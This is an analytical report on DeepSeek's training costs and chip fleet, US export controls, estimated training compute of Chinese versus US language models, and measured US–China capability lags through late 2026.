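Comparing V3 with Llama makes V3 look especially efficient because Meta chose a design that uses every parameter. Amodei instead compares V3 with Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months before he wrote. He guesses that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 4-fold a year, and puts V3 about 2-fold behind the leading US models of a year earlier. By those estimates, V3 would be on trend if it cost about an eighth as much to train as those US models.

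V3 would be exactly on this trend if the comparable US models had cost about $45 million. But that figure depends on Amodei's guess about the trend. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) cites a slower rate, at which algorithmic progress halves the compute required every eight months, or reduces it 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, V3 would be on trend if the US models had cost about $32 million. Amodei gave no exact cost for Claude, so V3 could have been somewhat ahead of the trend or behind it. He also had an interest in the answer, because he ran a competitor and was calling for stricter controls. But even if the US models had cost $90 million, V3 would be only two to three times ahead of the trend, a much smaller gap than headlines suggested by comparing $6 million with billions.

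V3's efficiency didn't mean the industry would need fewer chips. Heim and Huang explain that better algorithms let a small developer reach an existing level of performance, but also let a company with more chips build a stronger model. Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered by March 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute has kept growing rapidly.

### The cost of R1

DeepSeek didn't disclose R1's training cost until September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published a peer-reviewed account in the journal Nature. The cost was $294,000, again at $2 per H800 hour. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), divides the 147,000 hours into three parts:

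- 101,000 hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for good answers.
- 5,000 hours to create examples for later training.
- 41,000 hours to train R1 itself.

DeepSeek used 512 H800s, a quarter of the number it used for V3. R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 about 80.

The $294,000 is the cost of adding reasoning to the existing V3 model. It excludes V3's pre-training and earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s. The chip time for V3 and R1 together comes to about $5.9 million. CTV News put the $294,000 alongside a 2023 statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training foundation models had cost much more than $100 million, but the two figures cover different stages of development.

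The disclosure also bears on a dispute from January. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), had suggested that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the original paper because it would reveal a larger stock of chips. Amodei thought that producing R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap. If the later numbers are complete, Amodei was right, because reporting the use of 512 chips would not have revealed a larger stock.

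### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation. They estimated that the companies' servers cost about $1.6 billion, and that operating them cost $944 million. High-Flyer also used the chips for its trading business, and they were kept at more than one location.

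Commentators soon described the 50,000 chips in different ways. Amodei said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, then corrected himself in his essay. Heim and Huang wrote of a cluster of 50,000 H800s. Patel and colleagues had warned that 50,000 Hopper chips were not the same as 50,000 H100s. In *DeepSeek*, his April testimony to a US House committee, Allen (2025) gave SemiAnalysis's full breakdown: at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s.

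| Version of the claim | Compute (H100e) | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s | 24,500 | 10,000 H100s obtained despite the controls |
| 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | More than a third of CNAS's median for all chips smuggled in 2024 |
| 50,000 H800s | 50,000 | 43% of all the H800s sold to China |

The mixed fleet is the most plausible version, and it has half as much compute as the others because an H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e. Amodei's correction made a big difference for training, although he wrote that it didn't change the situation much. He had put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of xAI's Colossus cluster by number of chips, but the factor would be four to six by rated speed.

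The evidence even for the mixed fleet is limited. According to Allen, SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources. Amodei and Allen both took the breakdown from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. SemiAnalysis probably calculated the $1.6 billion in spending from the number of chips, in which case that figure doesn't confirm the breakdown either. The fleet estimate is also hard to reconcile with the minutes leaked in July 2026, which imply that DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-series equivalents until that spring, although High-Flyer may have owned many of the chips SemiAnalysis counted.

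The 10,000 H100s are the most disputed part because Nvidia could never legally sell H100s to China. Allen pointed out that DeepSeek would have a reason to hide any it had, and that some Chinese media reported it had used them for R1. Nvidia described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with export controls, and later confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Neither statement rules out smuggled H100s elsewhere in DeepSeek's fleet.

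For V3 itself, the technical evidence supports DeepSeek's account. The H800's links to other chips in the same server have less than half the bandwidth of the H100's. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism, a method that splits individual calculations across several chips and needs very fast links. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that a developer using H100s would have had much less reason to make such choices. This shows that DeepSeek designed V3 for H800s, though it could also have had other chips.

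A more cautious estimate counts only the 2,048 H800s and the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021. Together they provide about 5,200 H100e. The full fleet that SemiAnalysis estimates, including the A100s, would provide about 27,700. V3's final run therefore used between 7% and 39% of the two companies' compute for two months, so the size of the run alone is not enough to work out their total.

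### What does the run show about China and export controls?

V3's training cost alone shows little about China's total compute, which was far larger than DeepSeek's. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, puts the number of H800s sold to China at 116,423. V3's cluster had fewer than 2% of them. At the same efficiency, all of the H800s together could provide the chip-hours for V3's training in one day.

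The H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them because the October 2022 US rule controlled a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed. Allen's government sources told him that officials expected Chinese buyers to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip for China. Instead, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links, which turned them into legal A800s, and it made the H800 from the H100 in the same way.

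Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't change the rule until October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China. V3 is good evidence that the original rule failed to keep powerful training chips out of China, but it doesn't test the October 2023 rule, because DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia had delivered earlier.

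RAND argues that DeepSeek would have struggled more if the US government had acted sooner, because it would have needed to use the much slower H20s instead of H800s. Replacing its 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. At $12,000 each, the H20s would cost $165 million, more than twice as much as the H800s. The run would have been more expensive and harder to organise, but still possible, since Nvidia had produced more than a million H20s by January 2025.

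Even a complete ban from October 2022 might not have prevented a run of this size. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, which it bought before any US restriction, had more combined rated speed than the V3 cluster. At the same utilisation, they could have done the work in about 37 days. Training on A100s would probably have taken longer than that, because they lack the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used, but it would have been feasible. V3 needed too little compute to test what the controls could prevent. Heim and Huang expected the controls to matter much more if the next generation of models required 100,000 chips.

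Some critics argued that the controls backfired by forcing DeepSeek to become more efficient. RAND replies that US companies also work constantly on efficiency, and that a shortage of chips limits the experiments that lead to new methods. If scarcity were an advantage, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. The controls did influence some of DeepSeek's engineering, such as its methods for coping with slow links between chips. But most of V3's savings came from using fewer parameters per token, which would have been worthwhile on any chip.

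DeepSeek also describes the restrictions as a burden. Liang said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Zhao and colleagues write that the network built for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". It is unclear how many more chips DeepSeek would have bought without the controls, because a company can build a network that supports more chips than it plans to buy.

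## How large are the largest Chinese training runs?

The largest Chinese training runs that outsiders can calculate from published figures took about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, probably used about twice that for Kimi K3 in July 2026, but it hasn't disclosed how much data it trained on. The largest US run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and later US runs may have been much larger.

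### What Epoch AI's trends implied

In January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for models from other countries. At 2.9-fold a year, Chinese models would have needed about two years to reach the level the others had reached. Two years of growth at that rate is an 8.4-fold increase, so models from other countries were using about eight times as much compute.

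Epoch AI fitted these trends to 49 Chinese models and 60 others, all of them among the ten largest in their group when they came out. Using only the single largest models gave growth of 3.1-fold in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere. Another statistical fit gave 3.5-fold and 4.3-fold, and put China only 1.5 years behind. The gap can be extrapolated with any of these rates:

later gap = starting gap × (growth elsewhere ÷ growth in China)^years

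| Trend | Growth in China | Growth elsewhere | Gap, January 2025 | Gap, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models | 2.9-fold | 4.8-fold | 8 to 1 | 23 to 1 |
| Single largest model | 3.1-fold | 4.2-fold | 8 to 1 (assumed) | 15 to 1 |
| Alternative fit | 3.5-fold | 4.3-fold | 6.5 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

All three versions imply a wider gap, but small differences in the growth rates more than double the result. On the main trend, China would be almost three years behind by the end of 2026.

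### Forecasts of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, and Manifold, a play-money prediction market, both hosted questions about when Chinese developers would pass particular thresholds.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, opened May 2023: first Chinese run of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | July 2024 | 28 May 2024 | Accurate |
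| Manifold: run in China above 10^25 FLOP reported before 2025 | 77% | Market still unresolved in June 2025 | Unclear |
| Metaculus, closed January 2025: delay between first Western and first Chinese run of 10^26 FLOP | 11.6 months | At least 17 months, unless China has an undisclosed run | Probably too short |
| Manifold, May 2026: run in China above 10^26 FLOP reported before 2027 | 73% | No public evidence of one | Probably wrong |

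Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023) used a threshold of about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The median forecast was five weeks later than the actual date, which fell well within the forecasters' middle range of February to November 2024.

The Manifold question *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* is hard to score because it required both a large enough run and a credible report with a valid calculation. DeepSeek-V3's training run used only a third of the threshold. A commenter asked whether Z.ai's GLM-4 counted, but it would qualify only if someone had published such a calculation.

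Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) forecast that China would reach that threshold 11.6 months later, with the middle half of forecasts between 6.6 and 16.1 months. xAI released Grok 4, which is well above the threshold, in July 2025, so the delay has already passed the top of that range. If an earlier Western model crossed 10^26 FLOP, the delay is even longer.

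Traders in Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* were confident partly because some of them overestimated how close existing Chinese models were to the threshold. One who bet on "yes" put DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model at 15–30% of it, but V3 is at about 3%. The reasoning of another trader, who bet on "no", has held up better. That trader argued that V3 was 33 times too small, that training abroad wouldn't count, and that Chinese developers might not publish enough to calculate a run's compute. These forecasts are weak evidence of expert opinion, since only 9 to 14 people took part in each.

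Forecasters also seem to have underestimated the absolute size of the gap. A related question, listed beside Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), concerned the difference in training compute in 2030 between the largest models from authoritarian and non-authoritarian countries. The median forecast was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used 19 times that amount, so the forecast can come true only if the largest runs on the two sides become almost equal.

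### The calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek has published both of the numbers needed to estimate the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its largest model of 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained the V4 models on "more than 32T" tokens, which gives a minimum:

6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

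The same report gives a more exact figure of 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 2.9 times as much as V3 used 18 months earlier, so the compute used in DeepSeek's largest run roughly doubled each year, which is slower than Epoch AI's trend for Chinese models. DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 32 trillion tokens, using another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

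V4-Pro falls 3% short of 10^25 FLOP by this rule, but its full total is probably just above that threshold. For V3, a fuller count of operations came to 13% more than the simple rule. The correction could be smaller for V4-Pro, because DeepSeek redesigned how the model compares tokens so that long texts need less computation, but even a quarter of V3's correction would put V4-Pro above 10^25 FLOP.

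V4-Pro's pre-training would take about 7.9 million chip-hours, or 65 days on 5,000 chips, at the speed DeepSeek's H800s sustained for V3. That fits the leaked minutes, which imply DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-series equivalents until spring 2026. The chip time would be worth about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour.

### Chinese runs since 2023

The table applies the same rule to other leading Chinese models. Confidence is high where the developer published both active parameters and training tokens, and lower where one of them is inferred.

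| Date | Chinese model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | US model for comparison (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | None known at 2.1 × 10^24 | Under 2.1 × 10^24 | Medium | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | Over 10 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | High | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 12 |
| Mid-2025 | Qwen3-32B | 6.9 × 10^24 | Medium | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 72 |
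| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | High | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 170 |
| Early 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | Medium | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 85 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | High | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 52 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | About 2 × 10^25 | Low | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 24 |

*ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, lists 36 trillion tokens for each of three smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In the table, the same figure is assumed for the 32-billion-parameter model. *Kimi K2* (2025) lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Moonshot's K2. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot then trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens to make K2.5, which roughly doubled the total.

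Kimi K3's training compute is the hardest to estimate. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Moonshot disclosed neither the number of training tokens nor the number and type of chips. K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters. Pre-training it would have taken 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 15.5 trillion, as many as Moonshot used for K2. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken 160 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as V4-Pro, so K3's pre-training was almost certainly below that threshold.

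The hardware Moonshot reportedly had would have been enough for a run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Next Web describes an arrangement for 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips from Alibaba. If these were as fast as H100s, they could have finished the run in about 35 days at V3's efficiency. If they were H20s, which are also Hopper chips, it would have taken almost eight months.

ByteDance has disclosed too little about its current Doubao models for this calculation, although it has more compute than any other Chinese developer. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy an eighth of its Seed team's projected compute for about a month. ByteDance could therefore have passed 10^26 FLOP without disclosing it, so the low figures in the table don't prove that a lack of chips has kept every Chinese run below that level.

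### Total parameters and training compute

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻. That total isn't enough to estimate the model's training compute, because only the parameters active for each token count toward it.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a technical newsletter article, explains how much total and active parameters can differ. Most of K3's layers contain 896 small networks, called experts. A router sends each token to 16 of them, and two more experts process every token. If Moonshot doubled the number of experts but still sent each token to 16, the model would have nearly twice as many parameters and need almost no extra arithmetic per token.

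From DeepSeek's V3 to V4-Pro, total parameters grew 2.4-fold, but active parameters grew only 1.3-fold. Most of the increase in compute came from the training data, which grew 2.2-fold. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but only 22 billion of them are active for each token. So if Alibaba trained both models on 36 trillion tokens, the larger one took about a third less compute.

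K3 has 2.8 times as many total parameters as K2 and 3.3 times as many active ones. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* attributes this to Moonshot's view that developers of open models had improved later stages of training while neglecting the size of the pre-training run. *Kimi K3* (2026) also reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than K2, so a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would match one of roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP using K2's methods.

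The usual formula underestimates training compute for some newer designs. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, for example, passes each token through the same group of layers several times (Willison, 2026). Each extra pass adds computation but no parameters. If half of a model's active parameters were in layers that ran three times, its true training compute would be double the estimate.

### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training estimates exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and trains on it. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. For V4-Pro, generating and training on a trillion tokens would add about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of its pre-training compute. The actual number of tokens could be much smaller or larger.

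Training DeepSeek-R1 from V3 took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3 itself. Developers have since made this process more elaborate. To make V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, used reinforcement learning on each, and then trained a single model to imitate them. For K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models and, for training and evaluation, created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in which a model can carry out tasks.

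These details show that the companies invested heavily in reinforcement learning, but they can't be converted into FLOP, because the task in a sandbox might take the model anywhere from a few hundred tokens to hundreds of thousands.

Developers seldom publish a compute total for this stage. They rarely explain why, but compute here is harder to summarise than in pre-training, where one token count covers almost everything. A total would have to include discarded attempts, models that score the answers, and specialist models that the company never releases. Publishing those numbers would also reveal a lot about the method to competitors.

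Reinforcement learning takes more chip time per FLOP than pre-training, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. If this stage adds 10% to a model's FLOP, and the chips achieve 5% of their rated speed instead of the 25% they achieved in pre-training, it would take half as many chip-hours as pre-training did.

### Missing US figures

Leading US companies usually don't publish their models' size or the amount of training data. The figure for Grok 4 is an Epoch AI estimate. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) describes it as the largest known in September 2025. Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, without a compute figure.

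The falling ratios in the table since mid-2025 are therefore misleading, because Chinese models grew while the US figure stayed at Grok 4's level. If the largest US run kept growing 4.2-fold a year, it reached 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, about 100 times the estimate for K3 rather than 24 times. But US companies may have made their pre-training runs smaller and used more compute for reinforcement learning. The table would also exaggerate the gap if the estimate for Grok 4 includes later stages of training, as it may, because the Chinese figures cover only pre-training.

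For its January 2025 trends, Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. It considered these figures more speculative than its others, though including them made little difference to the growth rates. The method also counts score gains from better algorithms as extra compute. Because the figures are derived from scores, they can't be used to test whether more compute produced better models.

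The 24 to 1 ratio for K3 is close to the 23 to 1 that Epoch AI's main trend implied for the end of 2026, but this doesn't confirm the extrapolation. The trend covered the ten largest models on each side, while the K3 ratio relies on an assumed token count and a comparison with Grok 4, a year-old US model. The evidence still suggests a wider gap than in January 2025, because K3 would trail Grok 4 by 12 to 1 even if it used twice the estimated compute.

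### Research compute and final runs

Comparing final runs also leaves out most of what developers spend on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on final runs with total spending on research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

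Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP for each released model and converted it into chip-hours, assuming that the companies used H800s at 15–35% of their rated speed for pre-training and at a lower percentage for reinforcement learning. They then multiplied the hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They matched each period's spending with models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for research before a model comes out.

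| Developer | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied final-run spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and 35 times as much on research compute overall. It spent 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs and 23 times as much overall. Comparing only final runs would make both Chinese companies look closer to OpenAI than they were, and would leave out any experiments that a company had cut to protect its final run.

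MiniMax's share may be higher because followers can copy methods that leading companies have already tested. Denain and Wu consider this plausible but unproven, since Z.ai is also behind OpenAI and its share is similar to OpenAI's. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

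These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Z.ai's total may omit research on its own hardware, which would make its true share lower than 12.3%.

If DeepSeek's share was also between 10% and 23%, V4-Pro's $16 million of pre-training would correspond to $70–160 million of research compute. The FLOP of a final run is useful for comparing individual models but is a poor measure of a developer's total effort, because two companies with equal final runs could differ more than twofold in the research compute behind them.

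### Chips and locations

The clearest evidence about hardware comes from developers' own accounts, which mostly describe training on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and Moonshot used the same chip for Kimi K2, according to InfoQ (2025).

Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* reports that Chinese developers mostly rely on foreign chips, with post-training and small models as the main exceptions. Its example of a small model, Z.ai's GLM-Image, has 16 billion parameters, probably a tenth to a hundredth as many as the largest Chinese models. Meituan's reported run on more than 50,000 Chinese chips was much larger. Blablová and Rahman expected developers to keep training on Western chips when they could get them, and to use Chinese ones despite the extra cost when they couldn't.

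Alibaba and ByteDance have trained language models in Southeast Asia, but the amount of compute they used isn't public. These runs would count towards the size of Chinese companies' models, though not towards the Manifold forecasts, which covered only training inside China.

Sources disagree about which chips Moonshot used to train K3. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300s and had used others in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. 华尔街见闻 judged that Moonshot had thousands of Hopper-equivalent chips but probably no large supply of Blackwell systems.

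Documents reported in November show a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 B300 servers in China, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, the 32 servers, with eight chips each, would provide only about 640 H100e. At V3's efficiency, the servers would need about three years to pre-train a model of K3's estimated size, so Moonshot must have used other chips for most of the work.

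## How far behind are Chinese models?

At the start of December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the US leaders on one widely used index. US government evaluations in the spring and early summer, which included private tests, had found lags of six to eight months. Most measures suggest that the lag held steady or shrank during 2026, even though the compute gap widened.

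### From test scores to months

A capability lag is the number of months between a US model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model reaching it. To measure this lag, analysts need a single scale for models released years apart. Individual tests rarely provide one because the best models eventually answer almost every question correctly, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

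For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and finds how long ago the leading US model was last at or below that level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of China's strongest models at the end of 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had reached 146.8 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had passed that score by December, so China was more than eight months behind.

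A lag calculated this way grows by one day every day, then drops when a Chinese developer releases a better model. Small differences in score can change the lag a lot. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, it would have counted as level with o3, and the lag would have been two or three months shorter. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, so the score could easily be off by half a point.

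A gap in points is a different quantity. It measures how much better the leading model is on a given day, and converting it into time requires the speed of US progress:

lag in months ≈ gap in points ÷ points the US frontier gains per month

In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI score of 154.0, almost 9 points above Qwen3-Max. The frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gap equaled about seven and a half months of progress, close to the lag from the day-by-day method. If the frontier had been rising twice as fast, the same gap would have equaled less than four months.

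Stanford University's AI Index gives a gap of 2.7 points between the best US and Chinese models. How long a lag that represents depends on how fast scores are rising. If the best US score rises by one point a month, the lag is less than three months. If it rises by a quarter of a point a month, as it might on a test that the leading models have nearly mastered, the lag is almost eleven months.

METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)).

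### The main measurements

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were on average 7 months behind US ones on the ECI. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

According to Epoch AI's newest figure, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been an average of four months and 8 points behind closed models since January 2026. This gap is a reasonable proxy for the US–China lag because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading US ones are closed.

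Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open models lagged closed ones by three months and about 7 points, so on a like-for-like comparison the lag grew slightly. The two averages therefore don't show that the lag fell from seven months to four.

The four months also look short for an 8-point gap, which would equal about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Faster US progress explains some of the difference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score a year earlier. At 20 points a year, an 8-point gap equals about five months of progress.

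In its own tests in 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models were behind US ones. It also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at its release in November but still trailed the US leaders (CAISI, 2025). In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (CAISI, 2026).

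CAISI uses a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best explain which models solved which tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

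In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how far open models lagged behind closed ones from May 2024 to December 2026, using a single index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He defines an open model's lag as the time between the first day a released closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open model's parameters became public.

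| Date | Measure | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | ECI, Epoch AI | All Chinese and US models | 7 months on average |
| January 2025 | Artificial Analysis, Raschka | DeepSeek-R1 at release | 130 days |
| From January 2026 | ECI, Epoch AI | Open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Raschka | Kimi K3 at release | 95 days |
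| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

### Kimi K3 and the autumn releases

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 led many observers to shorten their estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the lag from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

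K3 was very close to the US leaders on several rankings. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Counterpoint Research (2026) reported. On the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

The results were much weaker in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best US models completed 28.5. In a test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code. The best models achieved it on an average of 20.

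K3 may have continued the earlier Chinese trend. Its preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the trend line, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Kimi K3*. The lag drops whenever a strong Chinese model comes out, so an estimate made the week K3 was released would have looked unusually favourable to China even if the average lag hadn't changed.

US developers soon moved ahead again. On 1 September, the best open model was 5 ECI points behind the leader, according to Mozilla. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 166 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had more. Fable 5.2 then reached 174. If the leader on 1 September scored about the same as Fable 5.1, K3's generation of open models was about 13 points behind Fable 5.2.

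Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of this gap. When its parameters became public on 4 November, it matched a score on Artificial Analysis's index that Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open model, with 337 points against 368 for Fable 5.2, but its lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot hadn't released anything better.

Raschka's release-day figures are therefore low points in the lag. K3 was 95 days behind when its parameters came out. If no other open model overtook it, the lag had grown to 194 days by the day before K3.1 Pro's release. The average over that period would be about 145 days, or almost five months, which is much closer to Epoch AI's average than to the 64-day lag that followed.

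The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered K3 to users 11 days before it planned to publish the parameters. If it kept to that plan, using the earlier date reduces K3's lag from 95 to 84 days.

### Different tests, different lags

Estimates can differ by several months even for the same model.

yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index to match each leading open model with the first closed model to reach the same score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, make similar matches with their own tests.

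| Chinese model | Tests | Comparable US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
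| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cybersecurity only | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 4 to 7 months |

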